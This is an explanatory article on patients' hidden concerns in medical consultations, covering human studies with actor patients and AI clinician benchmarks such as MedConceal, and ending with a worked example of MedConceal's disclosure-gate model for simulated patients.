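# Testing clinical AI agents against human clinicians on simulated patients with hidden concerns

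## Why patients hold back concerns and how doctors have been tested on drawing them out

Patients often leave things out when they talk to a doctor. They may not mention that they fear a test result, believe a drug is dangerous or cannot afford it. A hidden concern is a fear, belief or practical obstacle that is relevant to a patient's care but that the patient does not volunteer. Elicitation means getting the patient to disclose it in conversation. Medical schools have long used actors to teach and examine this skill. Researchers also test AI systems in conversations with software that simulates a patient. In tests published in 2026, the simulated patient withholds some concerns, and both AI systems and human clinicians try to draw them out.

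*Listening for What Matters* (2016), a set of teaching slides by Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, shows how a patient's concern can stay hidden. The patient, "Aaron James", was an actor with a script, and the doctor did not know it. James was 42 and his asthma had flared up. He had lost his insurance and could no longer afford to use his brand-name inhaler every day. He did not mention this, but he did remark, "Boy, it's been tough since I lost my job." The doctor offered sympathy, said something about the economy and moved on to allergies. James left with a higher dose of a medicine he already could not afford and a referral for lung function tests. The plan looked sound because guidelines recommend stepping up treatment when asthma is badly controlled. Another doctor heard the same remark and asked whether the trouble was affecting his health care. James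 then explained about the cost and went home with a prescription for a much cheaper generic.

### How much patients keep back

Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 US adults online. One sample, with a mean age of 36, came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The other came from a commercial survey panel and was limited to people aged 50 and over. Respondents said whether they had ever avoided telling a health care provider each of seven things, such as that they disagreed with a recommendation or were not taking a prescription as instructed. In the younger sample, 81.1% had withheld at least one of the seven, compared with 61.4% in the older sample.

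Respondents most often held back that they disagreed with the clinician (45.7% in the younger sample and 31.4% in the older). Fewer held back that they had not understood the instructions (31.8% and 24.3%). From a list of reasons, they most often picked not wanting to be judged or lectured, which applied to 81.8% and 64.1% of nondisclosures. Embarrassment was a reason for 60.9% and 49.9%, and many people said they had not wanted to take up more of the clinician's time. People in worse health were somewhat more likely to have held something back.

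These figures count everyone who has ever stayed silent, so a person who did so once counts the same as one who does so regularly. They don't give a rate per visit. Neither sample was drawn at random from the population, and none of the seven questions asked about money, which was James's problem.

Evidence about single consultations is older and comes from far fewer patients. In *Patients' unvoiced agendas in general practice consultations*, Barry, Bradley and colleagues (2000) followed 35 patients of 20 general practitioners in England. They interviewed each patient before the appointment about symptoms, worries and wishes, taped the consultation, spoke to the doctor the next day and interviewed the patient again a week later. Only four of the 35 had voiced everything on their minds. Patients mostly reported their symptoms and tended to leave out their worries about the diagnosis, their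 own theories of what was wrong, side effects, their social circumstances, and not wanting a prescription.

One mother brought in her three-year-old daughter with a cough. She had told the interviewer that she would rather avoid antibiotics, but she did not tell the doctor. He diagnosed an ear infection, assumed she had come for antibiotics and prescribed amoxicillin. The mother concluded that the infection must be serious and gave her daughter the full course. Interviewed afterwards, the doctor said the prescription had been unnecessary.

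Barry and colleagues found problem outcomes in 14 of the 35 consultations, and in every one they traced at least one problem to something the patient had not said. But 17 of the 31 patients who left something out had no problem outcome, and the same two researchers coded both the agendas and the outcomes. The study supports only the conclusion that nearly all patients leave something unsaid and that this sometimes matters a great deal.

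The interviews beforehand were essential to this design because neither a recording of the consultation nor the doctor's notes would show what the patient decided not to mention. Scoring doctors on how well they draw out concerns requires knowing those concerns in advance. Researchers usually know them because they wrote them into a script.

### Actors as patients

A standardized patient is a person trained to play a patient from a script, for teaching or assessment. Every candidate meets the same case, so differences in what they find out depend more on the candidates than on the patients. Standardized patients are commonly used in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students rotate through timed stations and perform a set task at each while an assessor scores them against a checklist. Checklists can reward communication as well as technique. *Comparison of Error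 Rates in Technical Skills and Contextual Skills* describes a station-based examination that gave 7 to 14 points per station for technical skills and 6 to 10 for contextual ones. The median score was 18 out of 20. But students in an OSCE know they are being examined and watched.

With unannounced standardized patients, doctors don't know which patient is an actor. The actor books an appointment, comes to a working clinic and presents a scripted complaint, often while carrying a concealed recorder. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014) had these actors rate the whole visit, including the medical assistants and how easy the clinic was to navigate. The method also catches errors that don't show up in the medical record. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* cites research that compared such visits with the record and reported that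 nearly a third of the recorded physical examination steps never took place.

### The Weiner study

Weiner's interest in the subject began with a patient he saw in 2002, described in The Hospitalist's *Patients' Circumstances Count in Care Planning* (2008). A woman preparing for weight-loss surgery said she was looking forward to taking better care of her son. Weiner found the remark unusual and asked about it. Her son had a fatal disease, she was his only carer, and she had not understood that the operation would incapacitate her for 40 days. She cancelled it. Weiner later tested 54 resident physicians using actors as patients, and more than half made serious errors.

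The full-scale study that followed was *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz, Weaver and colleagues, 2010). Between April 2007 and April 2009, the researchers sent unannounced actors to 111 internists at 14 practices in the American Midwest, ranging from academic clinics to a safety-net provider and Veterans Affairs (VA) facilities. Each internist saw up to four actors, for 399 visits in all. The study looked for what Weiner calls contextual errors, which are plans that are wrong for a particular patient because the doctor overlooked the patient's circumstances or behavior.

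There were four cases, each in four variants. In every variant the actor dropped two clues, or "red flags", one pointing to a possible medical complication and the other to a possible complication in the patient's life. The variants differed only in what the actor said if the physician asked about a clue, which the researchers call probing. A physician who never asked could not tell the variants apart. The table below shows how the asthma case worked, and its last column gives results for all four cases together.

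| Variant | What the asthma patient reveals if asked | Right plan for the asthma patient | Error-free care, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing that changes the picture | Raise the steroid dose or add a second maintenance drug | 73% |
| Biomedical | Signs of acid reflux, which is causing the symptoms | Treat the reflux | 38% |
| Contextual | He cannot afford the inhaler and skips days | Prescribe a cheaper generic | 22% |
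| Both | Reflux and the cost problem | Deal with both | 9% |

Physicians probed 63% of the biomedical clues and 51% of the contextual ones. Most planned care correctly when the clues had no hidden cause and following the guidelines was enough, but fewer than one in four plans were free of error when the cause was the patient's life circumstances.

Failure to ask explains only some of the wrong plans. Weiner and colleagues report that a correct plan usually required probing, but that probing was not sufficient. If physicians probed about half the clues in the contextual variant, as they did overall, and 22% of visits ended with a correct plan, then by a rough calculation more than half of those who asked still got the plan wrong. Drawing out a concern and responding to it usefully are separate skills, and the later AI tests score them separately.

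With only four cases, the percentages depend a good deal on which cases the researchers chose. Every visit also contained an opportunity for a contextual error, so the study measures how often physicians make such errors when the chance arises, not how often they do so in ordinary practice. The same actors had earlier played the same cases to 59 fourth-year medical students, who knew they were seeing actors. *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) found that the students outperformed the experienced internists on probing both kinds of clue and on planning care, most likely because the internists did not know they were being tested.

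A reviewer reading the charts would have missed nearly all of these errors. *Uncharted territory* (Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues, 2012) estimated that the mistakes from the same visits cost about $174,000, of which only $8,745 was visible in the medical records. If a doctor raises James's dose, the chart shows worsening asthma and a stronger prescription, which looks like appropriate care. The point about the charts doesn't depend on the dollar figure, which relies on the convention of valuing each missed treatment at its own price. Schwartz and Weiner owned a company that sold assessments using unannounced actors.

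### The same question with real patients

Scripted visits leave open whether any of this affects real patients. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (2013), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues asked patients at two VA clinics to carry hidden recorders into appointments with resident physicians who had agreed to take part. In 403 of the visits, coders found 548 clues, such as missed appointments or diabetes that was no longer under control, that something in the patient's life might be interfering with their care. The residents followed up 32% of these clues with a question. Patients turned out to have an actual obstacle in 208 cases, sometimes because they mentioned it unprompted, and the residents adapted the care plan to it in 123 of those cases.

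Other coders, who did not know how the doctor had performed, then followed the medical records for up to nine months to see whether the original problem had improved at all. It had improved in 68 of 96 cases (71%) where the plan took account of the obstacle, and in 28 of 61 (46%) where it did not. The study did not randomly assign patients to attentive doctors, and some obstacles are easier to plan around than others, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the obstacles. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap, 73% against 46%, in a much larger VA project.

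In that project's 4,496 recorded visits, clinicians asked about 3,768 of 6,860 clues and found an obstacle 57% of the time. Patients volunteered an obstacle for 821 (about 27%) of the 3,092 clues that clinicians didn't ask about. *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs* (Salehi, Schwartz and Weiner, 2026), a small pediatric study, counted 50 clues, of which residents probed six. Parents offered an explanation unasked for four of the other 44. The comparison probably overstates how much asking helps, because some clues are false alarms and clinicians may ask about the more obvious ones. Even so, a doctor who waits for patients to volunteer their obstacles will miss many of them.

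### Three frameworks that later tests borrow

The AI benchmarks take some of their scoring from older research on consultations. In the Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS), a coder splits everything the clinician and patient say into units that each express one complete thought, then gives each unit a single code. *Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations* describes a version with 37 codes. Some codes cover biomedical content and others cover social and emotional content, so researchers can calculate measures such as how far the clinician dominated the conversation.

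The Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES) deal only with emotion. *How Do Medical Students Respond to Emotional Cues and Concerns* defines a cue as a verbal or nonverbal hint at an unpleasant feeling, and a concern as a clear statement of one. Coders also note whether the clinician invited the cue or concern or the patient expressed it unprompted. Because a patient has already put a VR-CoDES "concern" into words, it is the opposite of a hidden concern.

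The Necessity-Concerns Framework is a theory that whether people take a medicine depends on how much they think they need it and how much they worry about what it might do to them. In *Understanding Patients’ Adherence-Related Beliefs about Medicines Prescribed for Long-Term Conditions*, Horne, Chapman and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies that had measured both beliefs by questionnaire. The framework doesn't include a method for coding conversations, but it suggests two jobs for a clinician, making the case for the treatment and easing the worry, and a scorer can look for each in a transcript.

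### From actors to software

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and hold conversations. An LLM can fill several roles in a simulated consultation. A clinician agent is an AI system that plays the clinician. A patient simulator is software, usually built on an LLM, that plays the patient from a written profile, much as the actor playing James worked from a script. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades the transcript or the answer the clinician submits at the end.

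All this setup is necessary because exam questions, a common way to measure what an AI system knows about medicine, give the candidate nobody to ask and so cannot test elicitation. Suppose an examiner turned the James case into a multiple-choice question. If the text mentions that he cannot afford his inhaler, the candidate no longer has to discover the problem, and any competent one will choose the generic. If the text leaves it out, the best answer on the page is to step up treatment, which is the mistake the real doctors made.

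*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that many earlier medical dialogue benchmarks assume a fully forthcoming patient. Some give the AI system the patient's complete profile, including their worries. Others mainly reward collecting facts that the patient would readily tell anyone who asked. A system can do well on either kind of test without getting a reluctant patient to share a concern.

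MedConceal is the most direct attempt so far to build a test without this flaw. Han and colleagues turned conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where clinicians answer health questions, into 300 cases. Each case has a chart that the clinician can read and hidden concerns, in four categories, that are given only to the patient simulator. In the first of two tasks, confirmation, the clinician has to draw out the concerns in conversation and then write them down. In the second, intervention, the clinician starts a new conversation about a different case and has to address the patient's main concern and steer the patient toward a target plan. The scoring of each clinician turn draws on RIAS, VR-CoDES and the Necessity-Concerns Framework. Han and colleagues compared 159 clinicians, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, with five AI systems: the commercial models Claude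 Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the small general-purpose model Qwen-3.5-9B, and the medical models Doctor-R1 and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B. The humans did better than the AI systems on intervention, with the same charts and conversations of about equal length.

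## What counts as a hidden concern

James's trouble paying for his inhaler has the four features that define a hidden concern. It was relevant to his care, because a doctor who knew about it would have prescribed something else. He knew about it and could have put it into words. He did not volunteer it. And a suitable conversation could bring it out, as the second doctor showed.

The relevance condition excludes private matters that would change neither the plan nor the way a clinician should explain it. The second condition excludes anything the patient does not know. In the version of James's case where acid reflux was to blame, he could describe the signs if asked, but he did not know that they explained his asthma, and working that out was the doctor's job. The fourth condition excludes anything the patient would never tell anyone, because it would be unfair to blame a clinician for missing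 it.

Read literally, the four conditions are too broad. They would include a penicillin allergy, which is relevant and known to the patient, and which many patients won't mention until someone asks. Two further restrictions exclude it. First, a concern must be a fear, a belief or a practical obstacle, and an allergy is a clinical fact. Second, clinicians ask everyone about allergies, but drawing out a concern usually takes a question that isn't on any standard list. With James, a single simple question was enough, and the hard part was noticing that there was something to ask about.

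"Not volunteered" is a matter of degree. In the large VA project, some patients mentioned an obstacle even after the clinician ignored the clue to it. A patient may volunteer a worry to one doctor but not to another, so whether a concern is hidden depends on the consultation.

### Facts the patient would give if asked

In many tests of AI doctors, the simulated patient withholds information but has no hidden concerns. In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced MAQuE, a benchmark of how well AI doctors ask questions. They used an LLM to break each patient's history into "atomic information units", the smallest facts that make sense on their own. The profile of a 65-year-old farmer with a dry, painful lower lip and a history of skin cancers breaks into 11 units, including "male", "has tried vaseline" and "denies licking lips frequently". The simulated patient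 uses at most three relevant units in each reply and is instructed to reveal only what the doctor directly asks for.

The farmer withholds information in a sense, since he won't mention Vaseline until the doctor raises treatments. But he has no reason to be reluctant, and the limit of three units applies however kind or brusque the doctor is. Some of the simulated patients are worried or frustrated, but they are still instructed to answer with information from the profile. When Gong and colleagues added the limit to a basic simulated patient, the share of units that GPT-4o-Mini collected fell from 51% to 44%, while its diagnostic accuracy barely changed. In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 collected the largest share, at 38.5%.

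These measures assess extraction, which means collecting information that the patient gives readily. The limit on questions may explain some of the shortfall. The AI doctors had at most ten rounds of questions, and ten replies of three units each would yield only 30 units, while the cases taken from a medical licensing exam had an average profile of 36.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, divides the information about each case among several AI agents. A patient agent has the history and symptoms, a "measurement" agent has the examination and test results, and a moderator has the correct diagnosis. The doctor agent has to question the first two before it names a disease, but the patient has nothing to hide. GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly when it had 20 interactions and only 25% when it had ten.

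In its bias experiments, AgentClinic comes closest to having patients withhold information. Some patient agents have instructions to distrust the doctor, for example because of the doctor's sexual orientation, and to let this affect their behavior. With the model Mixtral-8x7B, such social biases in the patient or the doctor lowered accuracy from 37% to about 33% on average. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that a patient who distrusts the doctor shares less. GPT-4 often did not play the part, and in the tests of gender bias it openly refused in 25 of 215 dialogues. However, the instructions do not give even distrustful patients a specific fact to hide, so a scorer cannot check afterwards whether the doctor uncovered it.

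### Worries the patient raises anyway

Other patients raise their worries without being asked. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is a test built around such patients, with 996 simulated online consultations. The researchers, from the Chinese company Ant Group, based 579 of them on published case reports and teaching materials, and 417 on real Chinese teleconsultations that they keep private. Each simulated patient has an agenda, an ordered list of things to ask, disclose, correct, decide or show, and each item has a trigger. In one case, a patient who has had surgery for kidney cancer brings up the risk of radiation when the doctor proposes more frequent CT scans.

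In a sample consultation, a man asks about a white patch on his tongue that has been growing for three months. The doctor agent, Claude Opus 5.5, orders a biopsy, answers his questions and asks whether there is anything else. The man then says for the first time that a dentist diagnosed the patch two months ago and prescribed an ointment. The doctor agent asks whether anyone took a tissue sample at that visit, learns that he has since had a biopsy, and cancels the new one.

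This late news was clearly relevant because it changed the plan. But a doctor in TeleMedBench does not have to draw out such information, because the simulator raises every applicable item left on the agenda before the consultation ends, even if the item's trigger never occurred. In MedConceal, a concern stays hidden unless the clinician draws it out.

In TeleMedBench's main comparison, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed only 23.4% of the public cases. This pass rate is a poor measure of how models handle concerns, because passing a case requires acceptable clinical decisions, consultation quality and use of software tools to record orders and notes. GPT-6 Astra's clinical decisions were acceptable in 30.2% of cases, while its consultation quality and tool use were each acceptable in more than 85%. Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the models left any of the patient's stated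 or implied worries unanswered, and found that they left none unanswered in 88% to 97% of dialogues. Answering a worry that the patient has already raised seems to be fairly easy for current models, and most of their failures have other causes.

### Guesses from the chart

A clinician can also name a concern correctly without the patient disclosing it. Suppose a chart describes a 58-year-old self-employed driver who has stopped taking his blood pressure tablets. A clinician who never asks him why might write down "worried about cost" and be right, because many patients in that position are.

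A clinician's guess about a hidden concern has some value if it leads to a question, but acting on it without asking is risky. In Barry's study, a general practitioner assumed that a mother had come for antibiotics, which she did not want. Han and colleagues therefore try to exclude guesses from the score. In the confirmation task, an LLM judge compares the clinician's written findings with the concerns in the patient's profile. The judge is instructed to accept a match only if the patient said something explicit to support it, and to give no credit for inferences from the chart or the likely diagnosis.

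### Five invented patients

The definition gives a clear answer for some patients and a doubtful one for others.

A man on a blood thinner doesn't think to mention that he also takes a herbal remedy that interferes with it. His use of the remedy is a clinical fact, and he names it at once when a nurse asks the routine question of what else he takes.

A woman says she is too busy for a colonoscopy but doesn't mention that her brother died after having one. This is a hidden concern with an outward sign, because "too busy" is a weak reason to skip an important test and a clinician could gently ask about it.

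Suppose a patient says, as he is leaving, that he is afraid his headaches mean a tumor. He has volunteered the fear, so it is no longer hidden when the visit ends, but he would have gone home without mentioning it if the doctor had hurried him out a minute earlier. Whether the doctor deserves credit depends on whether giving patients room to speak counts as drawing them out. It probably should, since good interviewers deliberately use silence and an unhurried manner.

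If a 15-year-old girl will not discuss contraception while her father is in the room, the clinician can learn of her concern only by arranging to see her alone. "Suitable conversation" therefore has to include the setting as well as the words. A text chat with only the patient cannot test whether the clinician would make that arrangement.

The last man keeps postponing heart surgery and sincerely blames his work. His wife thinks he is terrified. If she is right, he may be unaware of the fear, in which case he does not hold it in the sense the definition requires. A good conversation might help him recognize it, but that is closer to forming a concern than to revealing one. Simulated cases avoid this difficulty because the concern is already written into the patient's profile.

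### The four categories in MedConceal

Han and colleagues worked with clinicians to sort hidden concerns into four categories. The first three examples in the table are invented, and the fourth comes from one of their cases.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or misconception | False beliefs about a diagnosis, treatment or risk, including beliefs that stem from mistrust | A man thinks insulin causes blindness because his aunt lost her sight soon after starting it |
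| Emotional discomfort or fear | Fear, anxiety, shame or stigma that makes a patient hesitate | A woman puts off a test for a sexually transmitted infection because she is ashamed |
| Communication barrier | Difficulty in disclosing concerns or in understanding advice | A man did not follow the explanation of his biopsy result and nodded anyway |
| Financial or insurance concern | Cost, coverage, transport or time off work | A patient with a knee injury lives on a remote island and has trouble with the cost and the travel |

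The categories overlap. The woman whose brother died after a colonoscopy is afraid, and she may also overestimate the danger. Each concern in MedConceal has only one label, so a clinician who understood her perfectly could still pick the wrong category. This problem affects scores based on the category more than scores based on the specific concern.

The communication barrier fits least well. A patient can disclose a fear or a money problem, but limited English affects the whole conversation, and a clinician will usually notice it within a sentence or two. "Difficulty in disclosing concerns" is odder still, because it is a reason for hiding a concern rather than a concern itself. In *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the simulated patients differ in education, mood, command of the language and occupation, but all the patients in a given case share the same clinical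 facts and only express them differently. Diagnostic accuracy still varied by about 7 to 8 points between the lowest and highest levels of education, so poor communication can do harm even when the patient is hiding nothing.

One form of communication barrier does meet the definition. A patient who has not understood the doctor and hides it, like the man who nodded, is holding back something relevant that a good question could bring out. Levy and Scherer's survey showed that this is common. A narrower category called "unadmitted confusion" would be easier to defend than the present one.

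### From a Reddit thread to a patient

Han and colleagues built their cases from r/AskDocs posts and comments dating from July 2013 to January 2026, keeping only threads marked as having a physician's response. The forum's moderators verify the credentials of anyone labeled a medical professional. Within each thread, the researchers followed a single chain of replies in which physician and patient took turns, starting with the physician's first comment. They required at least eight turns, or four exchanges, because longer conversations are more likely to contain follow-up questions and details of the patient's life.

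Next, they used a GPT model to rank the candidates by how common the medical problem was and kept the top 300, so that clinicians would not lose marks for being unfamiliar with a rare disease.

Each conversation then became a structured profile. It covers the patient's age, education, background, personality, family and current life situation, as well as the reason for the visit and the medical history. A separate list contains the hidden concerns, each with a short description, a category, a confidence score and snippets of the thread as evidence.

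The clinician sees only the parts of the profile that cover the patient's description, the reason for the visit, and the medical and surgical history. The simulator also has the psychosocial details and the hidden concerns.

For the intervention task, each profile also names a primary concern, the hidden concern that matters most to the patient's care. The profile gives the patient's initial preference and a target plan, and the clinician can see both. The target plan comes from the original thread. Because there is only one, scoring is a problem when another plan would be just as reasonable.

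To find cases with a clear target, Han and colleagues prioritized conversations about goals of care, prognosis and the end of life, and conversations about misinformation, distrust and alternative beliefs. This probably tilts the benchmark toward patients who disagree with their doctors. Someone like James, who accepts the medicine but can't pay for it, doesn't fit naturally into either group, although the benchmark does include some practical obstacles, as in the island case.

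The cases cover a wide range of medicine. Gastroenterology is the largest named specialty, with 40 cases, followed by family medicine (29), dermatology (28), cardiology (22) and psychiatry (20). Another 51 cases belong to medical specialties that weren't on the researchers' list, such as infectious disease and gynecology. Only two cases fall under oncology and one under geriatrics, although cancer patients and frail older people have some of the most serious conversations in medicine, and hidden concerns may matter most in those conversations.

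### How serious the concerns are

Han and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate the severity of each primary concern. Severity means how much the concern could interfere with coping or care if nobody discovered and dealt with it, not how sick the patient is. The model rated 6 of the 300 concerns as low, 219 as moderate and 75 as high.

In a blind audit of 100 of these labels, the second rating matched the first in 75 cases and was never more than one level away. That looks better than it is, because most of the labels are "moderate" and two careless raters would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

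κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The audit gave a kappa of 0.374, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Observed agreement (*p*ₒ) was 0.75 and chance agreement was about 0.60, so the raters achieved 0.15 of the possible 0.40 improvement over chance. A weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less, was 0.448. On the usual verbal scale, the unweighted value is "fair" and the weighted value is "moderate".

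Most of the uncertainty is about whether a concern is moderate or high. The audit therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that few of the concerns are trivial, but much weaker support to any comparison between moderate and high ones. Real patients have many small worries, and a clinician has to judge which ones deserve time. MedConceal can hardly test that judgment because it includes only six minor concerns.

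### Were these concerns ever hidden?

The main objection to MedConceal is that its cases come from people who shared their concerns openly on a forum. Nobody asked them whether they had kept those concerns from their own doctors, and some may have told their doctors everything.

Han and colleagues reply that the forum is a good place to look because people may write under a pseudonym what they would be too embarrassed to say in a clinic. They also point out that the concerns come from patients' own words, not a clinician's imagination. They accept that the original patients never confirmed the labels, and they describe the concerns as supported by patients' text rather than as "ground-truth mental states".

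The reply is plausible and consistent with the surveys of nondisclosure, in which fear of judgment was the most common reason people gave for staying silent. But knowing that forum posts can contain concerns that patients hide elsewhere isn't enough to tell whether a particular concern in the 300 cases was hidden. Barry and colleagues could tell this for their patients because they had interviewed them beforehand.

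How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is used for. The actor who played James wasn't really short of money, but the case was still a fair test of whether doctors would ask. MedConceal can likewise compare clinicians on concerns that the simulator withholds, whether or not the original posters told their doctors about them. But it can't show which concerns patients typically hide, or how often.

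### Who is missing

People who post on r/AskDocs chose to do so, mostly write in English and can describe their problems in text. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark underrepresents urgent cases, as well as people with little internet access, limited English or very low health literacy. These people are the most likely to face communication barriers, which are one of the benchmark's four categories.

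The eight-turn requirement also selects for people who kept answering a physician's questions in public, who are probably more forthcoming than average. It excludes patients who gave one short answer and stopped replying, though they would be better models of reluctance. The simulator therefore has to add reticence that the source conversations may lack.

### Whether the models have seen the threads

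Any public thread may also have been in a model's training data. A model trained on one of these threads might connect the details on the chart with the worry the poster went on to describe, and ask about it straight away. The human clinicians would be very unlikely to have this advantage. The rule against crediting guesses doesn't remove it, because a well-aimed question can prompt a real disclosure. Rewriting the threads as structured profiles makes them harder to recognize, but not impossible.

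Zhu and colleagues raise the same problem for the public cases in TeleMedBench but did not measure its size. Their private cases allow a rough check. With text-only input, the best model passed 25.0% of the private cases and 22.4% of the public ones, so there is no sign that familiarity with the public cases helped. However, the two sets differ in language, source and type of patient, which could hide an advantage.

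In MedConceal, prior exposure to the threads would favor the AI systems, so it cannot explain why human clinicians did better on intervention, though it could have raised the AI scores on confirmation. Comparing scores by thread date could help test this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and cannot have learned from anything posted later, so a clear drop in its scores on threads from after that date would suggest that it had benefited from seeing the earlier ones.

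## How a simulated patient withholds and reveals a concern

A simulated patient's profile includes a hidden concern, but the simulation also needs a rule, called the disclosure gate, for when the patient may reveal it. If the gate opens too easily, any clinician who asks enough questions will uncover the concern. If it hardly ever opens, good and bad clinicians will get similar scores.

### Why an instruction is not enough

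An LLM that plays a patient tends to overshare if its prompt contains the whole profile, even when the prompt also tells it to be reticent. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), which describes a simulator for psychiatric assessment, lists unprompted oversharing as a documented problem with simulated patients. In *PATIENTACT*, Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) had one AI therapist talk to four simulators playing the same woman, who was depressed after criticism at work and conflict with her partner. In the simulator Patient-ψ, which has the full profile in its prompt, she talked about "walking on eggshells" by the fourth turn and was suggesting her own solutions by the seventh.

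Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, measured the problem using AI companions, which are chatbots for emotional support. Each simulated user talked once to a considerate companion and once to one that did what that user could not stand. Users scored 1 if they shared feelings only with the considerate companion, −1 if they shared only with the other, and 0 if they treated both alike. Users played by a large model with no special training averaged 0.09 in Chinese and 0.14 in English, so the companion's behavior made almost no difference to whether they shared feelings. Training on conversations with gated disclosure raised the averages to 0.53 and 0.68.

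Written rules helped some models more than others. A smaller model without the training scored 0.24 whether or not its prompt explained what each disclosure required. GPT-5.3 did follow such explanations, and the effect shrank by about two-fifths when the researchers removed them. But even a model that follows the rules leaves no record of when and why it disclosed a concern, and a benchmark needs that record for scoring. MedConceal therefore uses explicit equations to determine when the patient discloses a concern, with an LLM supplying some of the numbers.

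### Three states and ten scores

Each hidden concern in a MedConceal case has a state. For concern *i* at clinician turn *t*,

*s*ᵢ(*t*) = 0 if the concern is hidden, 1 if it is revealed, and 2 if it is addressed.

A case with *k* concerns has *k* of these values. They can only go up, because no rule turns a revealed concern back into a hidden one.

After every clinician turn, a turn evaluator, the LLM GPT-5-mini, scores what the clinician wrote. It receives the current turn, a few recent clinician turns and any unanswered question from the patient. It returns a list of ten scores between 0 and 1, *z*(*t*). Han and colleagues adapted the first seven scores from RIAS, VR-CoDES and the Necessity-Concerns Framework and wrote the last three for the benchmark.

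| Feature | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Data gathering | Asking for medically relevant information or clarifying it |
| Emotional responsiveness | Acknowledging the patient's feelings and worries |
| Partnership | Inviting preferences and sharing the decision |
| Concern elicitation | Inviting the patient to voice worries |
| Space provision | Leaving the patient room to elaborate |
| Necessity support | Explaining why the recommended plan is needed |
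| Concern mitigation | Dealing directly with a risk, misconception or obstacle |
| Plan specificity and safety-netting | Giving concrete steps and saying when to seek help |
| Pending-question coverage | Answering the patient's latest question |
| Meta-probe risk | Asking in category labels, as if from a checklist |

An eleventh number, *o*ᵢ(*t*), measures how much the words in the clinician's turn overlap with the written description of concern *i*. It also runs from 0 to 1.

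The ten scores describe the whole turn, so they are the same for every concern in the case. Only the overlap links a turn to a particular concern. The doctor who helped James asked whether his trouble was affecting his health care, which shares almost no words with "cannot afford his inhaler". "Can you afford your inhaler?" shares several. Assuming the model gives overlap a positive weight, the second question counts for more. This rewards clinicians for being specific, which is often right, but it also rewards a lucky guess from the chart and undervalues a good question that uses different words.

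### When a concern opens

A logistic model, which converts a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, combines the eleven numbers:

*p*ᵢ(*t*) = σ((*w* + δᵢ) · *x*ᵢ(*t*)), where σ(*y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*y*)).

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the list *z*(*t*) with *o*ᵢ(*t*) added at the end. The weights *w* are the same for all concerns, and δᵢ adjusts them for concern *i*'s family. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

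Han and colleagues call *p*ᵢ(*t*) a probability, but the simulator does not use it as a chance of disclosure. It adds it to a running measure of evidence:

*E*ᵢ(*t*+1) = α*E*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − α)*p*ᵢ(*t*).

This is an exponential moving average. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old evidence survives each turn. The concern then changes from hidden to revealed if either of two conditions holds:

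*E*ᵢ(*t*+1) ≥ *T*ₕ, or *E*ᵢ has been at least *T*ₗ for *N* turns in a row.

The gate has a high threshold, *T*ₕ, and a lower one, *T*ₗ, so it responds either to strong evidence or to weaker evidence that lasts. An optional setting tightens the thresholds as the patient reveals more concerns.

The simulator blocks any reveal on a turn that the evaluator classifies as "meta-category probing", even if the other rules would allow one. An example is "Do you have any misconceptions, emotional discomfort, communication barriers or financial concerns?" Without the block, a clinician agent could draw out the concern just by reciting the four categories. The block also makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a real patient might well answer such a blunt question. In the eight-turn version of the intervention task, the evaluator flagged 41.7% of Qwen-3.5-9B's turns as meta-category probing, compared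 with 1.8% of the human clinicians' turns.

These equations barely use the patient's answers. The state therefore records that the clinician has done enough for the patient to reveal the concern, but the LLM that writes the patient's reply still has to put it into words.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a benchmark case. They use α = 0.65 and a threshold of 0.20, the published settings that Han and colleagues used as the starting point for their sensitivity tests. The evidence starts at zero, every clinician turn has the same *p*, and the concern opens as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold.

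With *p* = 0.4, each turn adds 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 to the evidence. The evidence is 0.14 after the first turn, 0.65 × 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.231 after the second and 0.290 after the third. The concern opens on turn two, but it would open on turn three if the threshold were 0.25.

| *p* on each turn | Evidence after turns 1, 2 and 3 | Opens at threshold 0.20 | Opens at threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.210, 0.347, 0.435 | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
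| 0.40 | 0.140, 0.231, 0.290 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
| 0.30 | 0.105, 0.173, 0.218 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
| 0.22 | 0.077, 0.127, 0.160 | Turn 6 | Never |
| 0.19 | 0.067, 0.110, 0.138 | Never | Never |

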